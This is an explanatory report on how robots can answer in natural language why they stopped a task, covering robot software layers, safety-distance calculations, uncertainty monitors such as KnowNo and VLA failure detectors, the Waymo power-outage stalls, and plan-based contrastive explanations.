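# Asking a robot in natural language why it stopped a task

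## How a robot comes to stop, and what people ask it

Explainable robotics studies how robots can give people reasons for their behaviour. For example, when a robot stops before reaching its goal, someone nearby, such as an operator, a householder or a nurse waiting for a delivery, may ask it why in ordinary language. "Stop" here means any interruption of a task, whichever part of the robot ordered it.

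Engineers have tried several ways of producing the answer. A program can compute it from the task plan, which is the sequence of actions the robot has chosen to reach its goal. A program can also trace the stop back through the log, a time-stamped record of what the robot's components sensed, decided and did. A large language model can take the log or a video as input and write a reply. If a single neural network controls the robot, it may also produce the reply, sometimes as text written before it outputs a movement. The philosopher David Lewis defined explaining an event as "providing information about its causal history", and Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) apply this definition to robots in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*. The causal history of a stop usually involves several separate programs.

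### The layers of a robot

*HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) describes robot software as typically consisting of many modules with different jobs. The division varies between robots, but a mobile robot usually has some version of six layers, and a stop can start in any of them.

Perception uses readings from cameras, laser scanners and wheel sensors to estimate where the robot is and what is around it. Errors at this stage affect later ones. *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot* gives an example in which an overexposed camera image (the fault) can make the detector miss a white glue bottle (the error), so the bottle is missing from the robot's knowledge base (the failure). A planner that uses that knowledge base could halt because it has no record of the bottle, even though the bottle is in plain view.

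The task planner decides what the robot does and in which order. *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (Wertheim and Brafman, 2025) describes systems in which the robot has a set of skills, such as navigating or detecting objects. A formal model specifies how each skill changes the world and its preconditions, the facts that must hold before the robot can use it. The planner searches for a sequence of skills that leads from the present state to the goal. If it finds none, the robot has no plan to execute.

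The execution layer starts each action, checks the result and chooses the next action. Many robots use a behaviour tree for this, a tree of conditions and actions that continually selects what the robot does. *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems* (2026) gives the example of a pick-and-place robot whose tree checks whether the battery has fallen below 30% and, if it has, switches to a fallback behaviour. When the fallback takes over, the task is left unfinished even though nothing has broken and the tree has worked as its designers intended.

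The motion planner works out a path through space and keeps the robot on it. In *The Marathon 2*, Macenski, Martín and colleagues (2020) describe how Navigation2 (Nav2) does this. Nav2 is an open-source system built on ROS 2, the second generation of the Robot Operating System, a common software base for robots. They tested it over 37.4 miles of a busy campus. A global planner computes the shortest route to the goal once a second, and a controller turns the stretch just ahead into speed commands. When the planner finds no path, the behaviour tree clears old obstacles from the map, in case perception put them there by mistake. It responds in a similar way when the controller fails. If these steps don't work, the robot clears all its maps, then spins on the spot, then waits for moving obstacles to move away. So a robot standing still in a corridor may be recovering, with its task still running.

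Below the motion planner, motor control converts speed commands into movement of the wheels or joints. A jammed wheel will stop the robot even if the plan was good. Communication between the layers can also fail. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* reviews several classifications of robot failure, one of which has a separate category for communication between modules, where data can be missing, distorted, mistimed or duplicated.

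The safety controller is a separate, certified system that can stop the robot whatever the planner has chosen. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built a research version for a robot that inspects nuclear sites. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, and an independent program, whose decision rules the researchers formally verified, must halt it as soon as an obstacle comes within 5 cm. Robots without certified hardware often have a weaker safeguard of this kind. ROS Index's *Nav2 Collision Monitor* describes a program that filters the navigation controller's speed commands and sets them to zero when too many obstacle points appear inside a chosen zone, but it does not claim that the program is certified.

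Some recent robots merge several of these layers into a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A robot controlled by a language model can still have separate layers. In *ROSClaw* (2026), the language model interprets the instruction and plans, while an executive layer between the model and the robot contains the safety rules and the emergency stop. When that layer blocks an action, the model has to plan again.

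### A robot at a locked door

A hospital delivery robot, for example, is standing in front of door D, which is locked. It has 30 units of battery, of which 10 must stay in reserve. The corridor behind the door would use 12 units and leave 18. The route by the lift would use 22 and leave 8, two below the reserve. The robot stops, and a nurse asks it why.

On these figures, the stop starts in the task planner. No plan exists because the corridor route requires an open door, and the door is closed, while the lift route breaks the battery rule. But the nurse would see much the same scene if the stop had started somewhere else.

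| Kind of stop | What orders it | How it could happen at door D |
|---|---|---|
| No plan exists | Task planner | The door is locked and the lift route costs two units too many |
| A precondition fails | Execution layer | The plan assumed an open door, and the check on arrival finds it locked |
| A movement fails | Motion planner or motor control | The door is open, but a parked bed leaves no path through it, or a wheel jams |
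| A monitor reports doubt | A program that estimates the chance of success | The door is open, but the estimate for the doorway falls below a set limit |
| The robot crosses a safety limit | Safety controller | A visitor steps into the protected zone in front of the robot |
| Someone intervenes | A person or the fleet system | A porter cancels the delivery, or the dispatch software withdraws it |

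Several rows can apply in sequence to a single stop. Wertheim and Brafman explain that many planning systems assume each action will work as modelled, compare the result with the predicted one, and plan again when the two differ. Such a robot might set out for the corridor on the assumption that door D is open, find it locked, search for a new plan, and find none that keeps the battery reserve. It stopped because a precondition failed and then no plan existed, so an answer that gives only one of these reasons is incomplete.

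A robot can also stop because of doubt or intervention, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Some monitors try to catch a failure before it occurs. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites work on navigation that estimates the probability of future failure from the planned motion and readings from several sensors. Intervention comes from outside the robot. In Nav2, for example, an operator can cancel a task from a graphical interface, and other programs can send the same command. The robot's software may then hold no information about the cause except that a cancellation arrived.

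It is hard to say how often real hospital robots stop for each of these reasons. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulates robots that share lifts and staff with the rest of a 200-bed hospital, and assumes a 0.98 chance that a mission runs without failure. That figure is not broken down by cause, such as a locked door or a jammed wheel.

The nurse cannot make the distinction by looking, either. *Helping or watching it happen* points out that people who use robots must often infer the cause of a failure from visible behaviour alone. They may also see a failure where the engineers see none. For this reason, *RFM-HRI* (2026), which presents a dataset on failures of a medical robot, separates two perspectives. A system-perspective error originates in the robot's components or algorithms. A user-perspective error is one that a person experiences through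 a mismatch or misunderstanding, even if the hardware and software are working correctly. The robot at door D has followed its battery rule exactly, but to the nurse it has failed to bring the delivery.

Love and colleagues note that users do not know a robot's architecture unless somebody tells them, so they ask "Why did the robot not go to the kitchen?" rather than "Why did pose estimation fail?" The system that produces the answer therefore has to find the responsible module.

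Developers have trouble with this too. When a robot running ROS 2 fails to follow its path, the software returns a number. ROS's *FollowPath* lists the possible meanings, including an invalid path, a failure to make progress, no valid control command and, for 100, "unknown". In a forum thread titled *Error codes in NavigateToPose/NavigateThroughPoses*, one developer asked only to know whether a failure came from the planner, because there was no path, or from the controller, because the robot was stuck. Macenski, in *[Nav2] Support for Error Codes and (New) Error Messages!*, announced that Nav2 now passes on a written message with the number, so that operators can read more detail.

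Even a correct error code may point to the wrong component. Suppose the Collision Monitor holds the robot's speed at zero because a trolley is in its zone. The controller keeps sending commands that never reach the wheels, and after a while it may report that the robot has failed to make progress. That report is accurate, but it leaves out the Collision Monitor, the only component that could identify the trolley as the cause.

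### What an answer can be true of

Suppose the robot replies, "Door D is locked." Three separate things could make that a good or a bad answer.

The first is the world, here the lock on the door. The second is the robot's belief about the world, meaning only what its software currently has on record, which is an entry for door D that reads "locked". The third is the process that caused the stop, the search that ruled out the corridor because of that entry and the lift because of the reserve.

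Planning research uses some of these terms differently, which can cause confusion. Wertheim and Brafman use "world state" for the information that the software exposes to the planner, which in this report's terms is part of the robot's belief. They reserve "belief state" for a set of possible states, or a probability for each. Many planners instead treat a single recorded state as fact, so they cannot weigh the chance that door D has opened since the last update.

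The state of the world, the robot's belief and the cause of the stop usually agree, but they can differ. Suppose a porter unlocked door D a minute ago and the robot's record still lists it as locked. "Door D is locked" is now false, but it still correctly describes the robot's belief and part of what caused the stop. A nurse who is told this and tries the handle will think the robot is broken or lying. The useful answer would have been that the robot's record lists the door as locked. Now suppose the door is locked and the record is right, but the robot stopped a metre short because its safety controller detected a trolley. "Door D is locked" is then true of both the world and the robot's belief, but it had nothing to do with the stop, so the robot will stay where it is even if the nurse fetches a key and opens the door.

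An explanation is faithful if it states what actually produced the behaviour, and plausible if a listener finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. In the trolley case, the answer about the door is highly plausible, since anyone can check that the door is locked, but it is unfaithful. Checking an answer against the scene therefore doesn't show whether it is faithful. A record of which component issued the stop command would settle that.

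Faithfulness also comes in degrees. In the original case, with no trolley, "Door D is locked" is faithful but omits the battery. With 32 units instead of 30, the robot could have taken the lift and still kept its reserve. A nurse who hears only about the door will look for a key. If the explanation also mentioned that the robot was two units short, the nurse might have it charged first, which could well be quicker on a night shift than finding someone with a key.

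The risk of an unfaithful answer has grown with language models, because they write fluently whether or not they have the relevant data. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* that a model without access to a robot's capabilities, decision-making and execution traces may confabulate, or make up an answer. A confabulated answer can be right by luck. Locked doors do stop robots, so a model that has only a picture of a robot in front of a door would often guess correctly. People may not question the answer, either. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) lists "robots do not lie" and "robot knowledge is correct" among the beliefs that people bring to a robot, though it adds that these change with experience.

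### What people want to ask

Researchers in explainable robotics have mostly studied why-questions. Wachowiak and colleagues collected 1,893 questions from 100 participants recruited online to find out whether users would ask anything else. Of the 22 scenarios they used, fifteen were short videos, averaging about 35 seconds, in which robots fold laundry, load a dishwasher or make tea. Most of the videos were cut from companies' and laboratories' public demonstrations. The other seven scenarios were written reports of what a household robot had done while its owner was out. Each participant saw four or five videos and two texts, and after each one wrote two questions about the robot's behaviour in that scene and two broader ones about its task and behaviour. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how important it was to them that a robot could answer each question.

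One researcher sorted the questions into 12 categories and 70 subcategories. A second person labelled a sample of 96 questions and agreed with the first on 79% of them, which is respectable for material this ambiguous. The largest category, with 21.4% of the questions, concerns details of execution, such as what the robot did, which objects it used, and what temperature it cooked at. Questions about the robot's abilities follow at 12.6%, then questions that ask it to assess its own performance at 10.7%, and why-questions at 9.8%. In 28% of the why-questions, the participant named an alternative, making them contrastive ("why this rather than that?").

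More surprisingly, participants rated why-questions second lowest in importance, at 3.58 after adjustment for individual raters' habits and the effect of each scenario. Only questions about the robot's mental state scored lower, at 3.53. Questions about potential issues scored highest, at 4.01. Most of these are hypothetical ("What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?"), and others concern how the robot makes sure that it is doing the job correctly. The gap of 0.43 between this category and why-questions is statistically significant but not enormous. No category scored below 3.5, so participants considered every kind of question at least moderately important.

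"Why did you stop?" probably matters more to people than the low average rating for why-questions suggests. Participants rated questions they had written themselves, and they had mostly watched robots succeed. Only a few of the written reports described a failure, such as a broken plate, and the researchers would like to add videos of robots making errors. Of the 190 why-questions, just 26 were about why the robot failed or could not do something, the subcategory closest to the nurse's question. The low average mostly reflects questions like "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?" The researchers observe that the high ratings went to questions about safety, failure and possible problems.

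An earlier experiment that did show a failure had similar results. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched a robot fail to hand over a cup because, unknown to them, the cup was slightly out of reach. The researchers varied how the robot moved and whether it shook its head, expecting some versions to make the cause clearer. In every version, participants said that the robot should explain itself. They wanted to know why it had failed and, where it had kept moving its arm, what it was trying to do. Where the robot had done nothing, they asked what it had been doing before. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) similarly found that users wanted explanations when a kitchen-cleaning robot's behaviour surprised them. A delivery robot that stops in front of a door would surprise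 anyone who expected it to go through. The users in the study wanted short explanations that gave the intention behind the action and the relevant circumstances.

People's questions also vary with their experience of robots. In Wachowiak and colleagues' data, 23.3% of novices' questions were about execution details, compared with 15.7% of experienced people's questions, and 9.8% were about the state of the surroundings, compared with 3.1%. The experienced group asked more often how the robot would cope with difficulties and how it made decisions. That group had only 24 people, compared with 76 novices, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

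The format of the scenario had a larger effect. Execution details made up 36% of the questions after a written report and 16% after a video, presumably because viewers had already seen many of the answers. The researchers compare the reader of a report to a supervisor who returns to a robot after it has finished its work. A nurse who finds a robot already standing at door D is in a similar position. She did not see it arrive, so she may need to know where it was going, whether it tried the door, and how much battery it has left before she can use its reason for stopping.

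## Stops ordered by safety systems and uncertainty monitors

Some robots stop when a number crosses a limit, such as a scanner's measurement of the distance to a person or a program's estimate of how likely the robot is to fail. The immediate cause of such a stop can be stated exactly as a comparison of two numbers, but a nurse who hears "0.83 exceeded 0.80" still doesn't know what is wrong or what to do about it. Whether the robot can tell her more depends on where the limit came from and what the measured number represents.

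### The distance a robot keeps from people

Robot arms that work near people in factories often use speed and separation monitoring. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the arm must slow down or stop before that distance falls below the protective separation distance. This is the distance the arm needs to come to rest before it could touch someone who is walking towards it. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for collaborative robots from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives it as:

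Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

For example, an arm might move at 1 m/s, take 0.1 seconds to react to a sensor reading and then brake at a constant rate for 0.3 seconds. The sensor allowances, C and Zd + Zr, are invented but plausible.

| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sh | The person's travel while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s = 0.64 m |
| Sr | The robot's travel during its reaction time | 1 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.10 m |
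| Ss | The robot's braking distance | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a body part can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it | 0.10 m |
| Zd + Zr | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | 0.06 m |
| Sp | Protective separation distance | 1.05 m |

If the scanner measures a person at 1.00 m, she is 5 cm inside the limit and the arm stops.

A better answer to her question than "You came too close" would be "You were 1.00 m away, and at this speed I have to keep 1.05 m from anyone who might walk towards me", because she may have been standing still while the arm swung towards her. The largest term in the limit, 0.64 m, assumes that she is walking towards the robot. According to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), the calculation uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s whenever the system doesn't monitor the person's actual speed. If the system measured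 her speed as zero, the limit would fall to 0.41 m and the arm would keep moving.

The limit also depends on the arm's speed. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) solves the rule for the highest safe speed at the current distance. In the example, if the arm brakes at the same rate, that speed is about 0.94 m/s. The contrastive question "Why did you stop rather than carry on?" therefore has a precise answer: the arm was moving about 6% too fast for a person at that distance.

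Other hardware would give a different limit. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates a limit of 0.236 m for the UR10e, a commercial robot arm, moving at 5 m/s with a reaction time of 4 milliseconds and a stopping time of 100 milliseconds. This excludes allowances for intrusion and for error in the person's position. The calculation uses a braking distance of 5 cm, which looks optimistic because an arm that slows evenly from 5 m/s in 100 milliseconds travels 25 cm. Even with that correction, a person at 1.00 m would be well outside the limit.

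Stopping at the limit also doesn't mean a collision was about to happen. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that functional-safety standards require designers to use worst-case processing times. The robot will usually react faster than the calculation allows for.

According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, ISO 10218-2:2025 now incorporates the content of ISO/TS 15066, including speed and separation monitoring. Anyone calculating a limit for a new installation should therefore take the terms and default values from the 2025 standard. Neither document was written for the robot at door D. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of ISO 10218, excludes healthcare robots and service robots in places open to the public, but a hospital robot's designers could still use the same arithmetic.

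### When the safety controller reports only a code

The safety controller does this calculation separately from the language interface, so the interface's answer can include only what the controller sends it. If the controller sends the measured distance, the limit and the time, the interface can give the full answer above.

Often the interface may receive only a code for the type of stop. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) has separate headings for emergency, protective and normal stops. Typically, a person triggers an emergency stop with a button, while a safeguard such as a scanner triggers a protective stop. The code therefore rules out some causes, but a protective stop could still follow from a person in the zone, an open gate or a fault in the scanner itself. With only a protective-stop code, the interface can reply, "A safeguard stopped me. I don't have a record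 of which one, or what it detected."

A language model that sees a worker nearby in the robot's camera image may go further and write that the robot stopped because of the worker. That would often be right, but the scanner may have detected something outside the camera's view, or the worker may have walked over only after the arm stopped. Comparing the times of the image and the stop would rule out the second possibility. Even then, the interface should present the worker as a possible cause: "My camera showed someone nearby just before I stopped, which may be why."

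If the safety controller sends the interface no information, the interface has only indirect evidence of why the robot stopped. The log might show that the robot kept sending movement commands while its joints stayed still. A safety stop would produce that pattern, but so would a jammed joint or a loss of motor power. The most useful reply would describe this mismatch and refer the operator to the safety controller's own display, rather than guess at a cause such as a nearby worker.

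### Stopping to ask for help

A robot can also stop because its planner is unsure which action is right. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for detecting this uncertainty, in *Robots That Ask For Help*. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option for anything not on the list. The model then answers a multiple-choice question over the five options, and the probability it gives each option's letter is that option's score. The robot keeps every option whose score reaches a cut-off. If exactly one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it stops and asks a person to choose.

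If the nurse tells the delivery robot to take a box to "the nurses' station" in a hospital with three of them, the model might give the east station a probability of 0.55, the west station 0.30 and the basement station 0.15, with almost nothing for the other options. With a cut-off of 0.20, only the east and west stations remain, so the robot stops and asks which one she means.

The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets thresholds using past cases with known answers. The developers collect scenarios like those the robot will meet, label the correct option in each, and record the model's score for that option. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios. To keep the correct option in at least 85% of new scenarios, the developers sort the 400 scores from highest to lowest and take the 341st (85% of 401, rounded up), which in this example is 0.20. Ren and colleagues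 also lower the cut-off slightly, so that there is a 99% chance that the scenarios they collected give a cut-off that meets the target. For tasks with several steps, they use the lowest score among the correct steps as the scenario's score.

With help, the robot is guaranteed to complete at least 85% of tasks in new scenarios drawn from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios, provided the person always picks the correct option if it remains on the list. This rate applies across tasks and doesn't give the odds for this particular box. The guarantee may no longer hold if the hospital opens a new wing and the instructions change. It still holds when the model's scores are poor estimates of probability, so a score of 0.55 need not mean a 55% chance. Poor scores tend to leave more options on the list, which makes the robot ask more often.

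This kind of stop is easier to explain than most because the surviving options are already in words. The robot can say, "I found two stations that could fit, east and west. Which one?" This explanation is faithful and also makes clear what the nurse needs to do. It doesn't include why the model gave the west station 0.30, which can't be determined from the scores. It also omits the developers' role in the stop, which was to choose the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.35, only the east station would have survived and the robot would have left without asking, but the developers would have had to accept more mistakes.

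### Waymo cars at dark traffic lights

Asking for help works only if someone answers in time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights and at one point affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos on social media showed several of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the road with their hazard lights flashing. A photo caption in the Bloomberg report described one Waymo car as "unable to detect traffic lights".

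Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives a different explanation. The company designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car may also request confirmation before it crosses. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion.

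If a passenger had asked why the car had stopped, "I've asked for confirmation and haven't had a reply" would have been closer to the cause than "The traffic light is out." The second answer would have been true and very plausible, but Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so a dark signal alone doesn't explain why one car waited and another drove on. The delay came from the queue of requests outside the car, so the car could have given that reason only if Waymo's central systems had sent it that information.

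Some cars had stopped for another reason. As the power cut continued, Waymo suspended the service and told its cars to pull over so that it could bring them back to their depots in groups. To someone on the pavement, these cars could have looked much the same as cars waiting for a reply.

This is Waymo's own account of an embarrassing incident, and it omits the number of cars that got stuck, how long they waited, and what makes a car ask for confirmation. The trigger may be a score crossing a threshold, as in KnowNo, or a fixed rule. Waymo responded by sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out.

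### Failure scores inside a VLA

A VLA is a single network that outputs movements directly, so it may not produce a list of options for a person to choose from. Researchers have therefore looked for warning signs in the network's internal activity. *SAFE* (2025) feeds the values from the VLA's final layer at each step into a much smaller network, which outputs a single failure score. This detector learns from complete runs labelled only as successes or failures. When the score passes a threshold, the robot can abandon the task or a person can take over.

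In simulation, on tasks the monitor had not seen in training, the better of its two versions averaged 78 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. This means that a randomly chosen failed run would have a higher peak score than a randomly chosen successful one about 78% of the time, so the score is a useful but far from certain sign of failure. The best alternative method reached 74.

The threshold again comes from conformal prediction, here calibrated on successful runs. The developers choose what share of successful runs may trigger a false alarm, such as 5%, and the method sets the threshold accordingly. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that this guarantee depends on exchangeability, which roughly means that new runs must resemble the calibration runs. Runs on new tasks often differ from them. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) built a detector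 in the style of *SAFE* and set it for 5% false alarms, but the rate averaged 26.5% on tasks the detector had not seen.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more failures. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, measured this with a similar predictor on ten simulated tasks. They counted a warning as useful only if it came before the robot's chances of recovery had nearly vanished. At a threshold of 0.5, the predictor gave a useful warning in 88% of failed runs but also raised an alarm in 64% of successful ones. At 0.9, the figures fell to 33% and 14%.

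A robot that stops after such an alarm may therefore have been doing fine. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also tested a simpler monitor, which raises an alarm when the gripper has barely moved for some time. On one set of simulated tasks, about 137 of every 1,000 runs failed, and the monitor caught about 121 of them. It also raised an alarm in about 63 of the 863 successful runs. About a third of its alarms were false, so a robot that explained each one by saying "I stopped because I was about to fail" would be wrong that often. It could always accurately say "I stopped because my failure monitor passed its limit", but that wouldn't be very helpful.

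The score can't supply the missing reason, because the detector reduces everything to one number. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines a runtime monitor as a function that turns the robot's observations and actions so far into a single value for how far they depart from a successful run. Glare on the camera, a slippery cup and an unfamiliar instruction could all produce the same value. This is part of why the method in *SAFE* works on new tasks. *SAFE* found that a failing VLA's internal activity looked alike across different tasks, and trained the detector to pick up that common pattern. The detector does not learn to report the differences between failures, which an explanation would need.

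The time of the alarm may not help much either. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) points out that during training, *SAFE* treats every moment of a failed run as a failure, even the early part where the robot is behaving normally. It gives examples where the alarm comes well before or after the actual mistake. An operator who checks the video at the moment of the alarm could find nothing wrong, or blame whatever happened to be in view.

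Some newer detectors provide more than a score. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues trained one that also predicts which of ten types of failure is coming, such as a failed grasp or a lack of progress (*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, 2026). On a real robot with an unfamiliar task, its first guess was only 8% more accurate, in relative terms, than always naming the most common type. The researchers suggest using its top three guesses to choose a response, for example by preparing for the riskiest of them. An interface could also report these guesses ("probably a problem with grasping or placing"), but the type of failure doesn't explain why it happens. A grasp can fail because the cup is wet or because the robot located the cup incorrectly from the camera image.

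To get closer to the cause, Rogers and colleagues split the VLA's internal activity into 2,048 features and looked for those most active in failed runs. Of the 30 runs in which one feature was most active, 29 failed. A vision-language model then described what the robot was doing when such features became active. The researchers tested how well these descriptions matched video clips the model had not seen. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the descriptions averaged 0.76, compared with 0.58 when shuffled. One description scored 0.42.

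Rogers and colleagues reasonably call the results "candidate causal explanations", since they found features that go together with failure. To show that a feature contributes to failure, researchers would need to change it and see whether the outcome changes. A feature that only describes a failure can easily be mistaken for its cause. For example, the feature linked to the 29 failures was most active when the robot was almost motionless beside the object it was supposed to move. An answer based on it would amount to "I stopped because I was stuck", which the operator could already see.

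## Answers computed from the task plan

A robot that chooses its actions with a task planner is easier to question than a VLA, because its engineers have written down the facts, actions and goals that the planner uses. A program can look up which fact ruled an action out, or change a fact and run the planner again. These methods give exact answers to questions like "Why are you doing this?" and "Why don't you take the lift?", provided the engineers wrote down the right information.

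### What the planner works with

Lindner and Olz, in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*, give a standard definition of a planning problem. A state is a set of facts, such as "door D is locked". Each action has preconditions, and its effects are the facts it changes. The robot can carry out action A in state s if s contains all of A's preconditions, written pre(A) ⊆ s. A planning problem consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal, which is also a set of facts. A plan solves the problem if the robot can carry out each action in turn and the final state contains the goal.

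Real robots also have to deal with time and quantities. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which actions have durations and can change numbers such as a battery level. The planner also tries to minimize a measure of each plan, by default its duration.

The hospital robot at door D needs only three actions. The battery preconditions below add the 10-unit reserve to what each route uses.

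| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Take the corridor | Robot at door D, door D unlocked, at least 22 units of battery | Robot on the ward, battery down by 12 |
| Take the lift | Robot at door D, at least 32 units of battery | Robot on the ward, battery down by 22 |
| Hand over the box | Robot on the ward, box on the robot | Box delivered |

In the initial state, the robot is at door D with the box and 30 units of battery, and the door is locked. The goal is "box delivered". Only the third action achieves this, and it requires the robot to be on the ward, which it can't reach by either route.

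### Following causal links

If door D is unlocked, the robot can plan to take the corridor and then hand over the box. A causal link connects these two actions because taking the corridor produces a fact ("robot on the ward") that the handover needs, and nothing in between undoes it. Links can also start from the initial state, as with "door D unlocked", or end at the goal.

Some planners record these links as they work. Otherwise, a program can find them by tracing each precondition back through the plan to the nearest action that produced it. If the nurse asks the robot why it is driving down the corridor, the program follows the links forward from that action to the goal. The answer is "I'm taking the corridor to get to the ward, so that I can hand over the box."

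Writing such sentences automatically is called plan verbalisation. In *PlanVerb*, by Canal, Krivić and colleagues, engineers tag each action with a verb, a subject and phrases such as "to the ward". The program puts the verb in the right tense and joins linked actions with words like "which will allow me to". It can also answer questions about single actions. When a user asked one robot why it went to the kitchen, the robot first asked which trip the user meant, because its plan included two.

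Canal and colleagues showed 42 people two descriptions of the same plan for two office robots. One listed every step without reasons, and the other summarized the plan and gave reasons. More than 80% of participants correctly answered questions about why the robots did certain things when they had the summary, compared with about half when they had the list. The difference is large, but the test was not very demanding, since the summary stated many of the reasons outright. The summary was also shorter, which may have helped.

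Causal links can produce odd explanations, though. Lindner and Olz describe a robot that serves the only coke in a fridge and then refills the fridge, because its goal includes keeping coke there. Refilling has "no coke in the fridge" as a precondition, so a causal link runs from serving to refilling. A program that treats every causal link as a purpose would report that the robot served the coke in order to refill the fridge.

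To avoid this, Lindner and Olz test whether a fact made the next action necessary or only possible. They suppose the fact had been false at that moment and check whether the robot could have reached its goal with fewer of the remaining actions. If there had still been coke in the fridge, the robot could have skipped the refill, so it can say that the empty fridge *required* the refill. The test also finds reasons that causal links miss. For example, a robot can apologise at any time, so no precondition connects its apology to having passed too close to someone, but without the close pass it would not have needed to apologise.

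They tried this on a real robot that asks a person to open a laboratory door, drives through, and then asks the person to close the door again to keep noise out of the office. The program took 120 milliseconds to compute and word the explanations for this three-step plan. The test could become very slow for long plans because its running time can grow exponentially with the number of steps, but finding ordinary causal links stays fast.

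These methods explain actions in a plan, so they help with a stop only if the robot had a plan. If it set out for the corridor expecting door D to be unlocked, a causal link connects the unlocked door to the corridor action. When the robot finds the door locked, it can explain why it needed the door unlocked: "I needed to go through door D to get to the ward and deliver the box." *Plan Verbalisation for Robots Acting in Dynamic Environments*, by Gavriilidis, Carreno and colleagues, extends verbalisation to cases like this for an underwater inspection robot. Their program uses the mission-monitoring software to get the type of error, its seriousness and details such as a faulty thruster. It then describes the error and the new plan, though at door D the robot has no new plan to describe.

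### Asking "why not the lift?"

A why-question can have more than one meaning. Krarup and colleagues illustrate this with a story they take from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. When someone asked Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he supposedly replied, "That's where the money is." Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner probably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. "Why did you stop?" is ambiguous in the same way. The nurse could mean "rather than go through the door", "rather than take the lift" or "rather than bring the box back".

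Krarup and colleagues asked 15 people to question plans in three scenarios. Of their 168 questions, 157 were why-questions, and the researchers classified 151 as contrastive. Both shares are far higher than in Wachowiak and colleagues' study, probably in part because Krarup and colleagues studied people who already knew the planner's model well. They also counted contrastive questions more generously. Participants most often asked why the plan included an action (75 questions), where the alternative is to leave it out.

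People's questions can also change as they get used to a system. Krarup and colleagues describe a drilling automation project where users at first mainly asked about the planner's model as a whole, to check that it was correct. Once they trusted it, they were more likely to ask about particular actions and their alternatives.

To answer a contrastive question, Krarup and colleagues run the planner again with the user's alternative built in. If the hospital robot had 50 units of battery and an unlocked door, it would take the corridor. The nurse might ask why it didn't take the lift, and the program would then:

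1. Translate her question into a constraint: the plan must include "Take the lift".
2. Add the constraint to the planning problem. One way is to create a new fact, "robot has used the lift", which only the lift action makes true, and add it to the goal.
3. Run the same planner on the new problem.
4. Compare the two plans. The corridor leaves 38 units and the lift leaves 28, so the robot can answer, "The lift would use 10 more units of battery."

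The nurse can then add another constraint and repeat the process. Every plan for the new problem also solves the original one, so if the robot's first plan was the best possible, the nurse's alternative can't beat it. Otherwise the alternative can be better, because many planners stop at a good plan rather than search for the best one.

In that case, the comparison also doesn't explain why the planner chose the first plan. It may have found that plan first. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations can't directly answer questions about the planning process. They describe the consequences of the alternative rather than the cause of the robot's choice, though the consequences are usually what the nurse needs to know.

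Comparing the plans is easy when one is better in every way. Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues (2025), in *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans*, use the example of a robot that can bring either tea in 6 steps and 27 seconds or cola in 8 steps and 59 seconds. Their program ranks one plan above another only if it has a lower cost, a shorter duration and fewer steps. Otherwise it does not rank them unless its users set a different rule, such as one that gives more weight to cost. If the lift were faster but used more battery, a hospital robot could also leave the plans unranked and report the time and battery use of each so that the nurse can choose.

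The planner may return a poor version of the user's alternative, such as a lift route with a needless detour, which would make the original plan look better than it is. To make the comparison fair, Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, repeatedly changes the problem and plans again to find a version that competes with the original plan. Hybrid systems combine separate actions with quantities that change continuously, such as a battery that drains as the robot drives. The thesis covers questions about replacing an action, leaving it out, moving it earlier or later, and limiting how often it occurs.

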